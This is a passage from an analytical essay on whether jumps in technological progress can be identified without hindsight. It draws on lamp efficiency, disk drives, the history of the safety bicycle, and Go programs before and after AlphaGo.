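Sood and colleagues estimated each lamp's rate of improvement in two ways. They divided the average size of an improvement by the average time between improvements, and they fitted an exponential to the whole series. The published rates are rounded, so the doubling times they imply for light per watt, given below, are approximate.

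| Lamp | Doubling time from steps and waits | Doubling time from an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 124 years | 35 years |
| Arc discharge | 70 years | 23 years |
| Gas discharge | 36 years | 35 years |
| LED | 7 years | 5 years |

A doubling in light per watt therefore represents between 5 and 124 years of progress, depending on the trend used. If LEDs doubled their efficiency in seven years, they would show no jump on their own curve, but they would be 117 years ahead of the trend at the slower of the two rates for incandescent bulbs. Those two rates differ more than threefold, so even a researcher who has settled on a predecessor can get a large or a moderate jump from the same data.

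Crossings can be equally ambiguous. LCD monitors first overtook cathode-ray tube (CRT) monitors in resolution in 1996. CRT monitors then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. An observer in 1999 could have concluded that the LCD's success had been temporary.

### Predicting the next five years

The 2012 paper proposed a model called Step And Wait, or SAW, to predict such irregular progress. It assumes that performance stays flat, rises by a step and then stays flat again. It estimates the size of each step and the length of each wait from the technology's own history and those of other technologies. A fuller version adds information such as when the technology entered its market and how many rivals it had.

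The researchers held back the final five years of data, 2005 to 2009, for 25 technologies in six markets and compared SAW's forecasts with those of eight other methods, the simplest of which assumed no change. Without the extra information that some versions used, SAW had a median error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale. The no-change forecast came second with 0.24, ahead of the logistic at 0.27 and the exponential at 0.45. If these are natural logarithms, as the growth rates are, an error of 0.24 means missing by about 27%. Adding the extra information cut SAW's error to 0.13, but every other model still did worse than predicting no change.

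Five years is a short period for testing forecasts about technologies that often go a long time without improving. By the paper's estimate, incandescent lamps went almost twenty years between improvements, so the no-change forecast was often exactly right. That forecast doesn't help someone who wants to know when one technology will overtake another.

All the models for which the paper gives separate results also did badly on LEDs, with errors ranging from 1.13, a factor of about three, to 1.47, a factor of more than four. No other technology in the sample produced errors this large in every one of these models. The forecasts must have been too low, because the models predicted that LEDs would improve by only about 10% a year, which is too slow to overshoot by a factor of three in five years.

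The paper nevertheless argues that its model, SAW, could have guided managers. General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells, but lithium-ion batteries leapt ahead in the 2000s, and Tesla used them in a car in 2006. The paper suggests that managers might have foreseen this with SAW.

The paper's data have no separate entry for lithium-ion batteries. By working principle they belong among galvanic cells, along with the lead-acid batteries they competed with. SAW's estimates of annual growth were 6% for galvanic cells and 19% for fuel cells, so a manager who relied on them would have had one more reason to choose fuel cells over lithium-ion. Only someone who already knew that lithium-ion mattered would have thought to give it its own curve.

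The paper makes a fair point about other people's forecasts, which is that a law like Moore's can be fitted to almost anything in hindsight if its rate isn't fixed. Moore's law began as the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled every year, and people have since applied it to many technologies at many rates. Kryder's law, the equivalent for disk drives, does specify a rate, with the amount of data stored per square inch doubling every 13 months, but magnetic storage took 28 months to double over the period in the study.

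### Christensen's disk drives

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the S-curve on disk drives in two 1992 articles titled *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. The first article examined components, such as the heads that read and write data. IBM switched fairly early from ferrite heads to newer thin-film heads. Some of its rivals kept refining ferrite heads and got much better performance from them than IBM had. When a company believed a component was near its limit, it stopped improving that component, so the component's curve flattened whether or not it had reached a physical limit.

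The second article dealt with whole drives, which shrank from 14 inches in diameter to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. Each smaller drive initially stored less than the larger ones and sold to different customers. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and an 8-inch drive held 60. Minicomputer makers had no use for the smaller drive, but desktop computer makers valued its size. Its capacity then grew faster than minicomputer makers' needs. The capacity they required was in effect an entry threshold, and once small drives passed it, these customers could choose a drive for its size.

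An observer in 1981 who graphed only capacity would have concluded that the 8-inch drive was winning. Christensen argued that the observer also had to ask how much capacity buyers needed. He later built this into a theory of disruptive technology, in which established firms lose to a product that at first performs worse by their main customers' standards.

Sood and Tellis tested the theory on their own sample and found little support for it. Newcomers whose technology started below the existing one caused only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the dominant one, and 25% of the cases in which a firm with a new technology overtook the market leader. But the study did not test Christensen's main example, disk drives, because its definition groups all of them with floppy disks and tape as one technology, magnetic recording. The move from 8-inch to 5.25-inch drives would count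 as a design change within that technology, so it could not appear in the data as a crossing.

### Were disruptive technologies labelled after they won?

Christensen's critics objected that nobody could tell a disruptive technology from a merely inferior one until it had succeeded. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, questioned the definition and whether anyone could use the theory to make predictions. Sood and Tellis quote Kostoff, Boylan and Simons, who wrote in 2004 that such technologies can be revealed as disruptive "only in hindsight".

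The Knowledge Problem blog post *Critiquing the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* separates what an observer can and cannot check in the definition of a disruptive technology. The technology must do badly by the industry's usual standards but well on something else. An observer can see this from the start, but a great many bad ideas also meet this condition. The technology must also improve quickly on the usual standards, and an observer can only learn later whether it does.

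In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh published a study of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples of disruption. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* says King and Baatartogtokh interviewed and surveyed 79 industry experts to ask whether each case fitted four elements of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reports that established firms were steadily improving their products in 53 of the cases but had overshot customers' needs in only 17.

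*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a later account of the study, reports that the other two elements also often fail. In almost 40% of the cases, established firms lacked the capabilities to respond to the threat. In a similar share, no disruptive newcomer displaced the established firms. Only seven cases, or 9%, fitted every element of the theory.

Hindsight could have affected even this low figure. The experts knew the outcomes of the cases they were judging, including when they judged whether firms that lost had been able to respond. Fischhoff's students changed their view of which facts mattered after reading a single sentence about the outcome, and these experts knew far more than that. The study is stronger evidence that Christensen's examples did not match his theory than that his theory would have failed as a forecast.

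Christensen replied to the charge of circularity in a 2015 article with Raynor and Rory McDonald. They wrote that "disruptive" describes the path a company takes, whatever the result, so some disruptive companies fail and some successful ones are not disruptive. They denied that Uber, despite its success, was disrupting taxis, because it had started with ordinary taxi customers and offered them a better service.

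This answers the charge if someone applies the label before the result is known. Christensen had tried this in his 1997 book, where he asked whether the electric car, then slow and short of range, was a disruptive technology. But most of his examples were historical, and a researcher who collects examples from history is likely to find the inferior technologies that later improved, because few people remember the ones that didn't.

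### Dosi's paradigms and Magee's domains

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed another way to draw the boundary of a technology, which he called a technological paradigm. He borrowed the idea from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Dosi's paradigm is a pattern for solving a chosen set of technical problems using chosen scientific principles and materials. The progress engineers make within a paradigm is a technological trajectory. Sood and colleagues give the example of magnetic storage, where firms spent thirty years competing to fit more data into each square inch.

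An observer can often recognise an established paradigm, without knowing how it will end, from the problems engineers work on and the changes they count as improvements. A new paradigm is much harder to identify, because a few laboratories that share a method may be founding one or pursuing a dead end, depending largely on whether others join them. Dosi doubted that anyone could rank competing paths in advance, and thought objective comparisons might be possible only afterwards.

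Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues begin instead with a function, such as storing information or turning electricity into light. They define a technological domain as all the devices that serve one function and draw on one recognisable body of scientific knowledge. Magnetic and optical storage are therefore two domains with the same function. Each domain has its own curve, and the best performance across all the domains that serve a function traces an envelope. In 2016 the group published improvement rates for 28 domains, ranging from about 3% to 65% a year.

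A function is easier to choose without hindsight than a domain. Someone in 1900 could have decided to follow light per watt without having heard of LEDs. Choosing a domain requires more judgement, because someone has to decide how broad a body of knowledge to include. If the domain covers all electrochemical batteries, lithium-ion's progress is hidden in a slow-moving average, and if it covers only lithium chemistry, the observer must have had a reason to single that out. Sood and Tellis's working principles raise the same problem. All these definitions can be applied in advance, but the observer has to decide how finely to divide technologies and then keep every resulting category, including those that look unpromising.

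### Forecasts that use only the data available at each date

Once the boundaries are fixed, a researcher can test forecasts fairly by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before some past date and comparing it with what followed. The 2012 paper did this in its five-year test. The main forecasting test in Sood and Tellis instead left out one technology at a time, so it could use data from technologies that came decades later.

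Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, ran hindcasts on 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They worked out how large the forecast errors should be at each number of years ahead, and found that errors from many technologies followed the same pattern.

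The arithmetic is straightforward if the shocks are independent. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and looks h years ahead, and let K be the typical size of a shock. The typical error is then:

K × √(h + h²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the trend imperfectly, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back. (Farmer and Lafond's own model lets the shocks in neighbouring years be related. If one good year tends to follow another, long-range errors are larger.)

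Dividing the error by the yearly trend expresses it in years of progress, as for a jump. If a technology improves by about 10% a year and its typical shock is also about 10%, that shock equals about one year of progress.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 6.3 years |

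In the bottom row, a technology with a short data record has about a one in six chance of being ten or more years ahead of its forecast after twenty years, even though its behaviour has not changed. AI Impacts would count that as a moderate jump. The risk is greatest when decades pass without a new best value, and small when new values arrive every year or two. Ordinary shocks of this size could not produce jumps of centuries.

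Other tests also found that errors grow steadily the further ahead a forecast is made. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) cites an earlier study, by Nagy and colleagues, in which the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each extra year. In that study, Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced, did slightly better than Moore's law, which predicts it from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) found that the two laws' errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size. Someone surprised by a technology's progress over time would probably also have been surprised by its progress per unit produced.

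Forecasting a crossing is harder because it combines the errors of two curves. Suppose a new technology is behind by a factor of 2.7 and the gap is closing by about 10% a year, so the expected crossing is ten years away. If both technologies have shocks of 10% and only five past changes on record, the new one has about a one in four chance of still being behind after twenty years.

A hindcast also needs many years of data, which people rarely collect for a technology that nobody uses. The typical errors therefore come from technologies that survived, and an observer choosing among several young technologies should expect to do worse.

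## The bicycle and the historians' objection to Whig history

Most technologies with long records are ones that survived, and historians have objected since 1931 to telling the past from the survivors' side. They call this Whig history, which presents the past as progress toward the present outcome and leaves out the losers or treats them as detours. A classic example in the history of technology is the safety bicycle, the low-wheeled machine with a chain to the back wheel that people still ride. People usually treat the penny-farthing as its predecessor, but that choice depends on what a rider wanted from a bicycle.

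### Butterfield's complaint

The Whigs were a British political party whose admirers credited it with the growth of liberty and parliamentary government. Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, objected to historians who sorted the people of the past into those who had helped progress and those who had resisted it. Such a historian might draw a line from Martin Luther through a succession of Whigs to modern liberty. Butterfield called this line "merely a mental trick" and said the historian then mistakes it for a line of causes. In his view, the modern world came out of the clash between Protestants and Catholics, often with results that neither side had wanted.

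He also thought the method determined in advance which facts would count. A historian who looks in Luther for signs of the twentieth century will find quotations that fit. Students in Fischhoff's study similarly rated a fact about British officers as more relevant after reading that the British had won.

According to the American Historical Association (2012), the phrase "Whig interpretation" had never appeared in print before Butterfield used it, and he cited none of the historians he was criticising. Others later used "Whig" for any history written in light of later events. Jardine (2003) counts Butterfield among the mainstream historians who resisted this broad use, and notes that older words such as "anachronistic" already described the fault. Historians of science adopted the term late but then used it often.

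Historians of technology criticized the view, expressed by the economist Robert Heilbroner, that the technical conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A web page with the same title as Butterfield's book, *The Whig Interpretation of History*, quotes the historian John Staudenmaier's reply. He argued that every design reflects the values and interests of the people who chose it, so a different choice could have led technology in a different direction.

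### The high-wheeler and its rivals

The penny-farthing, which riders at the time called the Ordinary, had pedals fixed to its front wheel, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. A 56-inch wheel covered 14.7 feet per turn, which gave a speed of 10 miles an hour at sixty turns a minute. To go faster at the same pedalling rate, the rider needed a bigger wheel.

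In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) asked how different groups of people saw the high-wheeled bicycle. Young men "of means and nerve" rode it for sport and wanted speed, so makers gave them larger wheels. Women and older men saw it as dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel and a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Respectable opinion also kept women off it, and they rode tricycles instead.

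Designers who wanted a safer machine lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork. The Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879 were high-wheelers modified in this way. Henry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 used a chain to drive the back wheel. The Science Museum Group's *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879*, gives the diameter of that wheel as 640 mm, or about 25 inches. If a chain turns a wheel of this size 2.2 times for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle travels as far as it would on one turn of a 56-inch wheel. The chain therefore removed the main reason for a high wheel.

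In hindsight Lawson had found the answer, but his machine failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the modified high-wheelers. Pinch and Bijker compare two diagrams of this history. One shows the Ordinary surrounded by many rivals, all of which people took seriously at the time. In the other, a single line passes through the successful designs, and the rest become dead ends. Pinch and Bijker attribute the single line to "retrospective distortion".

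The museum describes the Bicyclette as the "first step in the evolution of the modern safety cycle". This describes the design fairly, since later bicycles also had a chain to the back wheel, but nobody in 1879 could have known that it was the first step toward anything. IEEE Spectrum's *It Took the Bicycle 200 Years to Find Its Way in the World* begins earlier, with a two-wheeled running machine that Karl Drais demonstrated in 1817. It treats the bicycle's slow arrival as the puzzle, but that arrival is puzzling only to someone who takes the modern bicycle as the goal.

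Pinch and Bijker also describe the invention of the safety bicycle as a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898, rather than a single event in 1884. At the start, people saw a wide variety of bicycles and tricycles. By the end, they took "safety bicycle" to mean a machine with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. The date affects the size of a jump because the formula subtracts the years since the last record. A bicycle that was exactly on trend in 1898 would be 19 years ahead if a researcher credited its performance to 1879.

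### The air tyre

John Dunlop and the other promoters of the air tyre at first meant it to reduce vibration. Small wheels shook their riders badly, and nearly every exhibitor of low-wheeled bicycles at one show offered a device to prevent the shaking. Sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't have this problem. Many engineers thought air tyres would make bicycles slip sideways on muddy roads, and the public found them ridiculous. One reviewer of a cycle exhibition, who had not tried the tyres, wrote that their ugliness alone was "sufficient to prevent their coming into general use".

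Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed when it came onto the track, until it beat all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give riders on high-wheelers a head start. The tyre turned out to solve a problem that racing cyclists did care about. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, names women, elderly men and racing cyclists as the groups that mattered most in Pinch and Bijker's account of how the safety bicycle got its settled form.

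Dunlop's tyre is a difficult case for anyone who wants to choose a measure in advance. A careful observer who asked Dunlop what his tyre was for would have recorded comfort and missed the gain in speed. The exhibition review, which was written beforehand, was wrong.

Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, challenged Pinch and Bijker's facts in 2002 and criticised their reliance on secondary sources. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that studies of this kind concentrate on people's choices and do little to show the influence of social structures. Hindsight can also affect a researcher's decision about which groups were relevant. But these criticisms do not justify treating the bicycle's history as a single line of development. Lawson's machine is in a museum as an ancestor of the modern bicycle, although few people bought it.

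### Race speed and falls per rider

If the measure is race speed, the safety bicycle's predecessor is the racing high-wheeler. An observer could have named it in advance, because it was the machine a new racing bicycle had to beat. Britain held its first championships for safety bicycles in 1889. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won all of them on air-filled tyres, while F. J. Osmond won all the high-wheel titles. Hardly anyone competed in the high-wheel races of 1892, and the organisers then abandoned them.

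To calculate the jump, a researcher would need winning times for high-wheelers, which are easy to misread. The high-wheelers' record stopped improving in the early 1890s partly because the best riders had left. Including those years in the trend would make earlier progress look slower and the safety bicycle's jump look larger. In 1894 the organisers allowed pacing in the longer events, letting other riders go ahead to set the speed and break the wind. The time for the 50-mile race immediately fell by about half an hour, so a large jump in race speed that year would be weak evidence that bicycles had improved.

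The researcher would also have to separate the effect of the tyre from that of the bicycle's design. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had both a 56-inch wheel and air tyres. The researcher could compare it with an older high-wheeler to see what the tyre contributed, and with an air-tyred safety bicycle to see what low wheels and a chain contributed.

Whether the safety bicycle reduced falls per rider depends on whose falls are counted. For a young man who used to race a high-wheeler, the comparison is with the high-wheeler, but for a woman who had never been allowed on one, it is with the tricycle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high-wheel rider fell three times a year, a safety bicycle rider once, and a tricyclist once in five years. Switching to the safety bicycle would then give the man a third as many falls and the woman five times as many.

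| Comparison | Falls per rider before | Falls per rider on a safety |
|---|---|---|
| High-wheel riders who switch | 3 a year | 1 a year |
| Tricyclists who switch | 0.2 a year | 1 a year |
| All cyclists, half on high-wheelers and half on tricycles | 1.6 a year | 1 a year |
| All cyclists, a tenth on high-wheelers and the rest on tricycles | 0.48 a year | 1 a year |

The same safety bicycle cuts falls by two thirds for one group and multiplies them by five for another. It never sets a record on an envelope that tracks the safest machine available at each date, because the tricycle is always safer. Many women gained a faster machine that they could ride, so this wouldn't make the safety bicycle a step backward for them. It would only mean that falls per rider was a poor measure of what they gained.

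*Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* (Schatzberg, 2014) recounts a similar dispute about cars in the 1960s. The car industry answered Ralph Nader's attack on its safety record by pointing out that deaths per mile had fallen for decades. But deaths per person had continued to rise, because Americans were driving more. Nader thought the cars on sale should be compared with the safer ones that engineers already knew how to build, rather than with older cars.

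Lienhard required that a good measure be one people had been trying to improve. The bicycle shows that different people may have been trying to improve different things. A researcher who chooses race speed adopts the sporting cyclists' goal, and should at least acknowledge that choice.

### Technologies that historians left out

An observer choosing a predecessor in advance needs to know about the rivals that failed, and historians wrote little about them. Pinch and Bijker repeat a claim that the first 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture*, the field's leading journal, contained only nine articles on failed innovations. Writers usually credit this count to Staudenmaier, who in *Technology's Storytellers* (1985) analysed nearly 300 of the journal's articles. If the 25 volumes contained at least that many articles, no more than about 3% were on failed innovations.

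In Sood and Tellis's sample, by contrast, 11 of the 29 technologies that entered an established market (38%) started behind and never overtook the leader. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a technology can trail its rival and still sell well. But the gap is too wide for historians' choice of subjects to be a reliable basis for estimating how often new technologies fail. Coopersmith complains in *The Elephant in the Room* that academics, especially historians, still give failure too little attention.

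Pinch and Bijker add that historians often treat a technology's success as needing no further explanation. Many histories of plastics begin with Bakelite and its excellent properties. But for about ten years after its maker published the process in 1909, few people recognised how good it was, and its prospects worsened during the First World War. In 1918 the sale of surplus wartime phenol, one of its ingredients, made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Any jump in Bakelite's price or sales at that point would therefore reflect the end of the war as well as the plastic's merits.

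Historians can often find evidence about technologies that lost out. Schatzberg found that a few firms and researchers kept developing wooden military aircraft during the 1930s, after metal had become standard. They published their work in trade journals, but historians of aviation almost completely ignored it. When aluminium ran short in the Second World War, all the major combatants built wooden aircraft, including the very successful British Mosquito. Schatzberg therefore has actual evidence of what happened when engineers kept using wood.

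In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) makes a broader criticism that also applies to sociologists such as Pinch and Bijker. He argues that most histories of technology are really histories of innovation. In a Spanish-language article, Edgerton quotes the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's complaint that scholars had concentrated on who did something first and ignored how quickly others adopted it. Shapin, reviewing Edgerton's later book in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, takes the main lessons to be that old and new technologies coexist and that the newest are rarely the most important.

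A record of the best performance at each date shows who did something first, so Edgerton's criticism applies to most measured jumps. The alternative is to measure what people used. Alcock and Brown's Atlantic flight in 1919 raised the speed record from 26 knots, set by a liner, to 106. If 1% of Atlantic passengers that year had travelled at 106 knots and the rest at 26, the average would have been under 27 knots. At the liners' usual rate of improvement, that gain equals less than four years of progress, too little to count as a jump, whereas the record rose by 351 years of progress. The average better describes how people travelled in 1919, but the record is an earlier sign of what travel could become.

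### Limits that engineers foresaw

In the history of the jet engine, the engineers themselves named the predecessor in advance. Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), explains how advances in aerodynamics during the 1920s led a few people to expect that streamlined aircraft would one day approach the speed of sound. Propellers would then fail, because the tips move forward with the aircraft while also going round:

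tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotational speed²)

When an aircraft flies at 500 miles an hour and its propeller tips rotate at 600, the tips meet the air at about 780, which is faster than sound. Piston engines and propellers were still improving, so a graph of their performance would have shown nothing wrong. Constant calls this a presumptive anomaly, a case where science gives engineers reason to expect that the existing technology will fail under future conditions, or that a different one would do much better. In 1928 Frank Whittle, then a British air force cadet, wrote a thesis about flying at 500 miles an hour, when fighters reached about 150. He applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930.

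The engineers Constant studied therefore connected piston engines to jets before anyone had built a jet aircraft, so the connection is not just a product of hindsight. This does not show that the turbojet was bound to win. Alan Griffith, another British engineer, had proposed in 1926 that a turbine should turn a propeller. People can also foresee a limit correctly and back the wrong successor. The United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft, which would have avoided the range limits of chemical fuel, before cancelling the programme in 1961. Constant chose to study the turbojet knowing that it had succeeded.

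A revolution in engineering need not produce a jump in performance. AI Impacts, for example, found no jump in the official airspeed record when jets took over in the 1940s.

Engineers' expectations can affect the trend itself. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that a technological trajectory, in Dosi's sense, can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers expect a certain kind of progress, so they work on it and raise money for it, and it happens. Missile guidance became steadily more accurate because military organisations kept asking for accuracy. Airlines used related navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough for them, they cared more about reliability and cost.

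If MacKenzie is right, the rate of progress in the jump formula partly reflects what people at the time believed. A predecessor may have been improving slowly because it was near a physical limit, or because its makers had stopped trying to improve it. Christensen found the second cause in disk-drive components, and White Star's decision to sell comfort instead of speed had the same effect on ocean liners. The next technology would make a large jump in either case, but if makers had stopped trying, more effort on the old technology might have made the jump smaller.

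### What the objection reaches and what it leaves alone

Butterfield wrote about politics and religion, and Pinch and Bijker wrote about the bicycle. None of them measured a jump against a trend, so applying their objection to such measurements is an inference.

The objection applies to the choice of lineage. A researcher who works backward from the safety bicycle will probably include Lawson's Bicyclette and leave out the Facile, although the Facile was the more serious competitor in the shops. Using an envelope, as with Kurzweil's series of computers, reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the measure, and the bicycle's rivals were each best at something different.

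The historians' objection also applies to claims that an outcome was inevitable. A smooth curve through successive winners makes each one look like the next step on a path, but its smoothness is not evidence that those particular machines had to win. The curve would be just as smooth if different machines had brought the same improvements at about the same times.

The objection doesn't change any recorded value, such as Alcock and Brown's speed or Fat Man's explosive power. Schatzberg describes Jack Brown's study of the Eads Bridge in St Louis, in which Brown argues that a rejected design was viable and almost certainly cheaper. If he is right, the bridge was less of a triumph than people had supposed, but the recorded length of its span doesn't change.

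The objection also doesn't make every jump a matter of opinion. If people at the time took several predecessors seriously, a researcher can calculate the jump from each. The atomic bomb is a large jump from any reasonable series of chemical explosives. The 1919 flight is a large jump from ocean liners but no jump from earlier aircraft, and reporting a single number would hide that difference.

### Starting from a known outcome

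Some scholars defend history written from the present. Dasgupta (2021), in *Whiggism, creativity and the historiography of technoscience*, uses episodes from the history of computing to argue that a Whiggish interpretation is fully justified for invention and discovery, because these are histories of creative work. The argument has some merit, because a historian has to compare a machine with earlier ones to judge how original it was, and has to know what came later to judge how much it mattered. Rupert Hall, a historian of science, went further and thought that historians in his field could not avoid Whiggism.

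The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that historians constantly describe events in terms of later ones. It is true that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, but nobody could have said so then, because nobody knew how long it would last. The word "predecessor" also describes a thing in terms of what came later. The high-wheeler was not yet the predecessor of the safety bicycle in 1878 and only later became so. Using the word does no harm unless someone assumes that people in 1878 could have used it.

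Butterfield conceded that studying the past with reference to the present might in some sense be unobjectionable, and even unavoidable. He objected to comparing the two directly and constantly, without regard for what happened in between.

A historian looking for the causes of a known outcome can therefore start from that outcome, just as anyone who asks why bicycles have low wheels has to start from the fact that they do. Grace similarly began with the atomic bomb's enormous lead and looked for an explanation in nuclear energy and critical mass. Schatzberg adds that historians must also consider how things might have gone otherwise, because saying that one event caused another implies that the second would not have happened without the first. Medical researchers who study a disease often start with patients who have it, but they also need a comparison group without it. Historians of the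 bicycle likewise need to study the Facile and the Xtraordinary as well as the machine that won.

The defence is weaker when the question is how often jumps happen, or whether someone could have predicted one. Starting from known successes gives the wrong frequency, however well a historian explains each success. A forecaster in 1879 had to choose among all the machines on sale or in development, without knowing which ones historians would later need to explain.

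## Go programs before and after AlphaGo

Computer Go is one of the few cases in which somebody charted a trend before the event it is now used to judge. Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that the program then beat Ke Jie, who was ranked first in the world, in May 2017. Two years before the first of these matches, a report described Go programs as improving at a fairly steady rate. DeepMind was between about 2 and 11 years ahead of that trend, depending mainly on which version of AlphaGo a researcher picks.

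### The trend published in 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) on 2 August 2013 (MIRI 2013). Grace wanted to know whether algorithms improve smoothly or in bursts. She found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades.

A stone is a unit of handicap. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the gap in skill. Each amateur grade is worth about one stone. Players work down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades from 1 dan.

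No single contest covered all three decades, so Grace combined several sources. The figures from 1980 onward are estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments. In the Ing challenges, which ran until 2000, programs played teenagers of about 6 dan with a large handicap. The programs improved unevenly, by a little under a stone a year on average. The handicap at which they could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not change during another three years. The best data come from KGS, an online server where programs played many games against people. One version of the program Zen gained close to one rank a year there between 2009 and 2013.

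The series already included one change of method. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. A new kind of tree search then let programs use the extra power. Grace's trend therefore spans two methods, which is a reason to expect it to hold through a third.

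### Christiano's estimate of the lead

Christiano used this series in 2021, in the same discussion with Yudkowsky in which they disagreed about the atomic bomb. To compare Grace's ranks with DeepMind's results, he converted them to Elo points. The Elo system expresses the gap between two players as a chance of winning:

chance that the stronger player wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

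A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of games, and one who is 230 points ahead should win 79%.

Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of schedule, then revised the lead to 11 years (Christiano et al.). DeepMind counted 230 Elo points as one stone, and he thought earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. He put AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead.

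He took off at least two years because DeepMind used more computing power during games. He also thought that ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences among the strongest players. These adjustments brought the lead down to 7 to 9 years. He then said his best guess, all things considered, was probably 10 years, and conceded that this was much more than 5.

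The 3,200 points roughly agree with DeepMind's own ratings. A Google DeepMind chart (2017) puts the tree-search program Crazy Stone at about 1,900, and the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) gives 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself, so the gap is about 3,300. Christiano called his end point AlphaZero, but he cited Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero came slightly later and also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a difference of about 70 points, but that opponent had trained for only three days, compared with forty for the version rated 5,185.

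The rate of 200 points a year is less certain. If programs gained one stone a year and each stone was worth 230 points, the rate would be 230 points a year. At that rate, 3,200 points would equal 14 years of progress, and the lead before any adjustment would be 9 years, just too small for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

Other evidence suggests a slower rate and a larger lead. Three games at the end of 1997 put the leading program, Handtalk, at about 6 kyu by computer-go.info's conversion. Christiano put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan. That is a gain of nine or ten ranks in fifteen years, or less than two thirds of a stone a year. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero would be about 17 years ahead of the trend. Three games are too few to outweigh Grace's other sources, but they show how much the estimated lead depends on a rate that nobody measured well before 2005.

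Christiano's two years for hardware look reasonable. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 on a 26-core machine, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. If each processor counts as one core, AlphaGo used 46 times as many, or about 5.5 doublings. Grace found that a doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels, so the extra processors were worth at most 550 points, or just under three years of progress. This estimate leaves out the graphics chips, but it also ignores the ordinary hardware growth already included in the old trend. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* concludes that it is unclear how much better AlphaGo was than earlier programs on equal hardware.

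His doubts about the ratings are harder to convert into years of progress. At a gap of 3,200 points, the weaker program should win one game in 100 million, so nobody can measure the gap by having the two play each other. Researchers have to add up smaller gaps between programs of intermediate strength, and the errors add up too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports three estimates of where one version of AlphaZero would fall on a rating list for human players, each from a different method: 3,174, 3,419 and 3,813. If those points are worth the same as Christiano's, the difference between the lowest and highest estimates equals about three years of progress.

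### Which version of AlphaGo to measure

DeepMind kept improving its program for two years after the match with Fan Hui, so the size of the lead also depends on which version a researcher stops at. The table uses DeepMind's approximate ratings and, like Christiano, treats Crazy Stone's rating of 1,900 as the level of Go programs in 2012.

| Version | Date | Points above Crazy Stone | Lead at 200 points a year | Lead at 230 points a year |
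|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1,200 | 3 years | 2.2 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 1,800 | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 2,900 | 9.5 years | 7.6 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3,285 | 11.4 years | 9.3 years |

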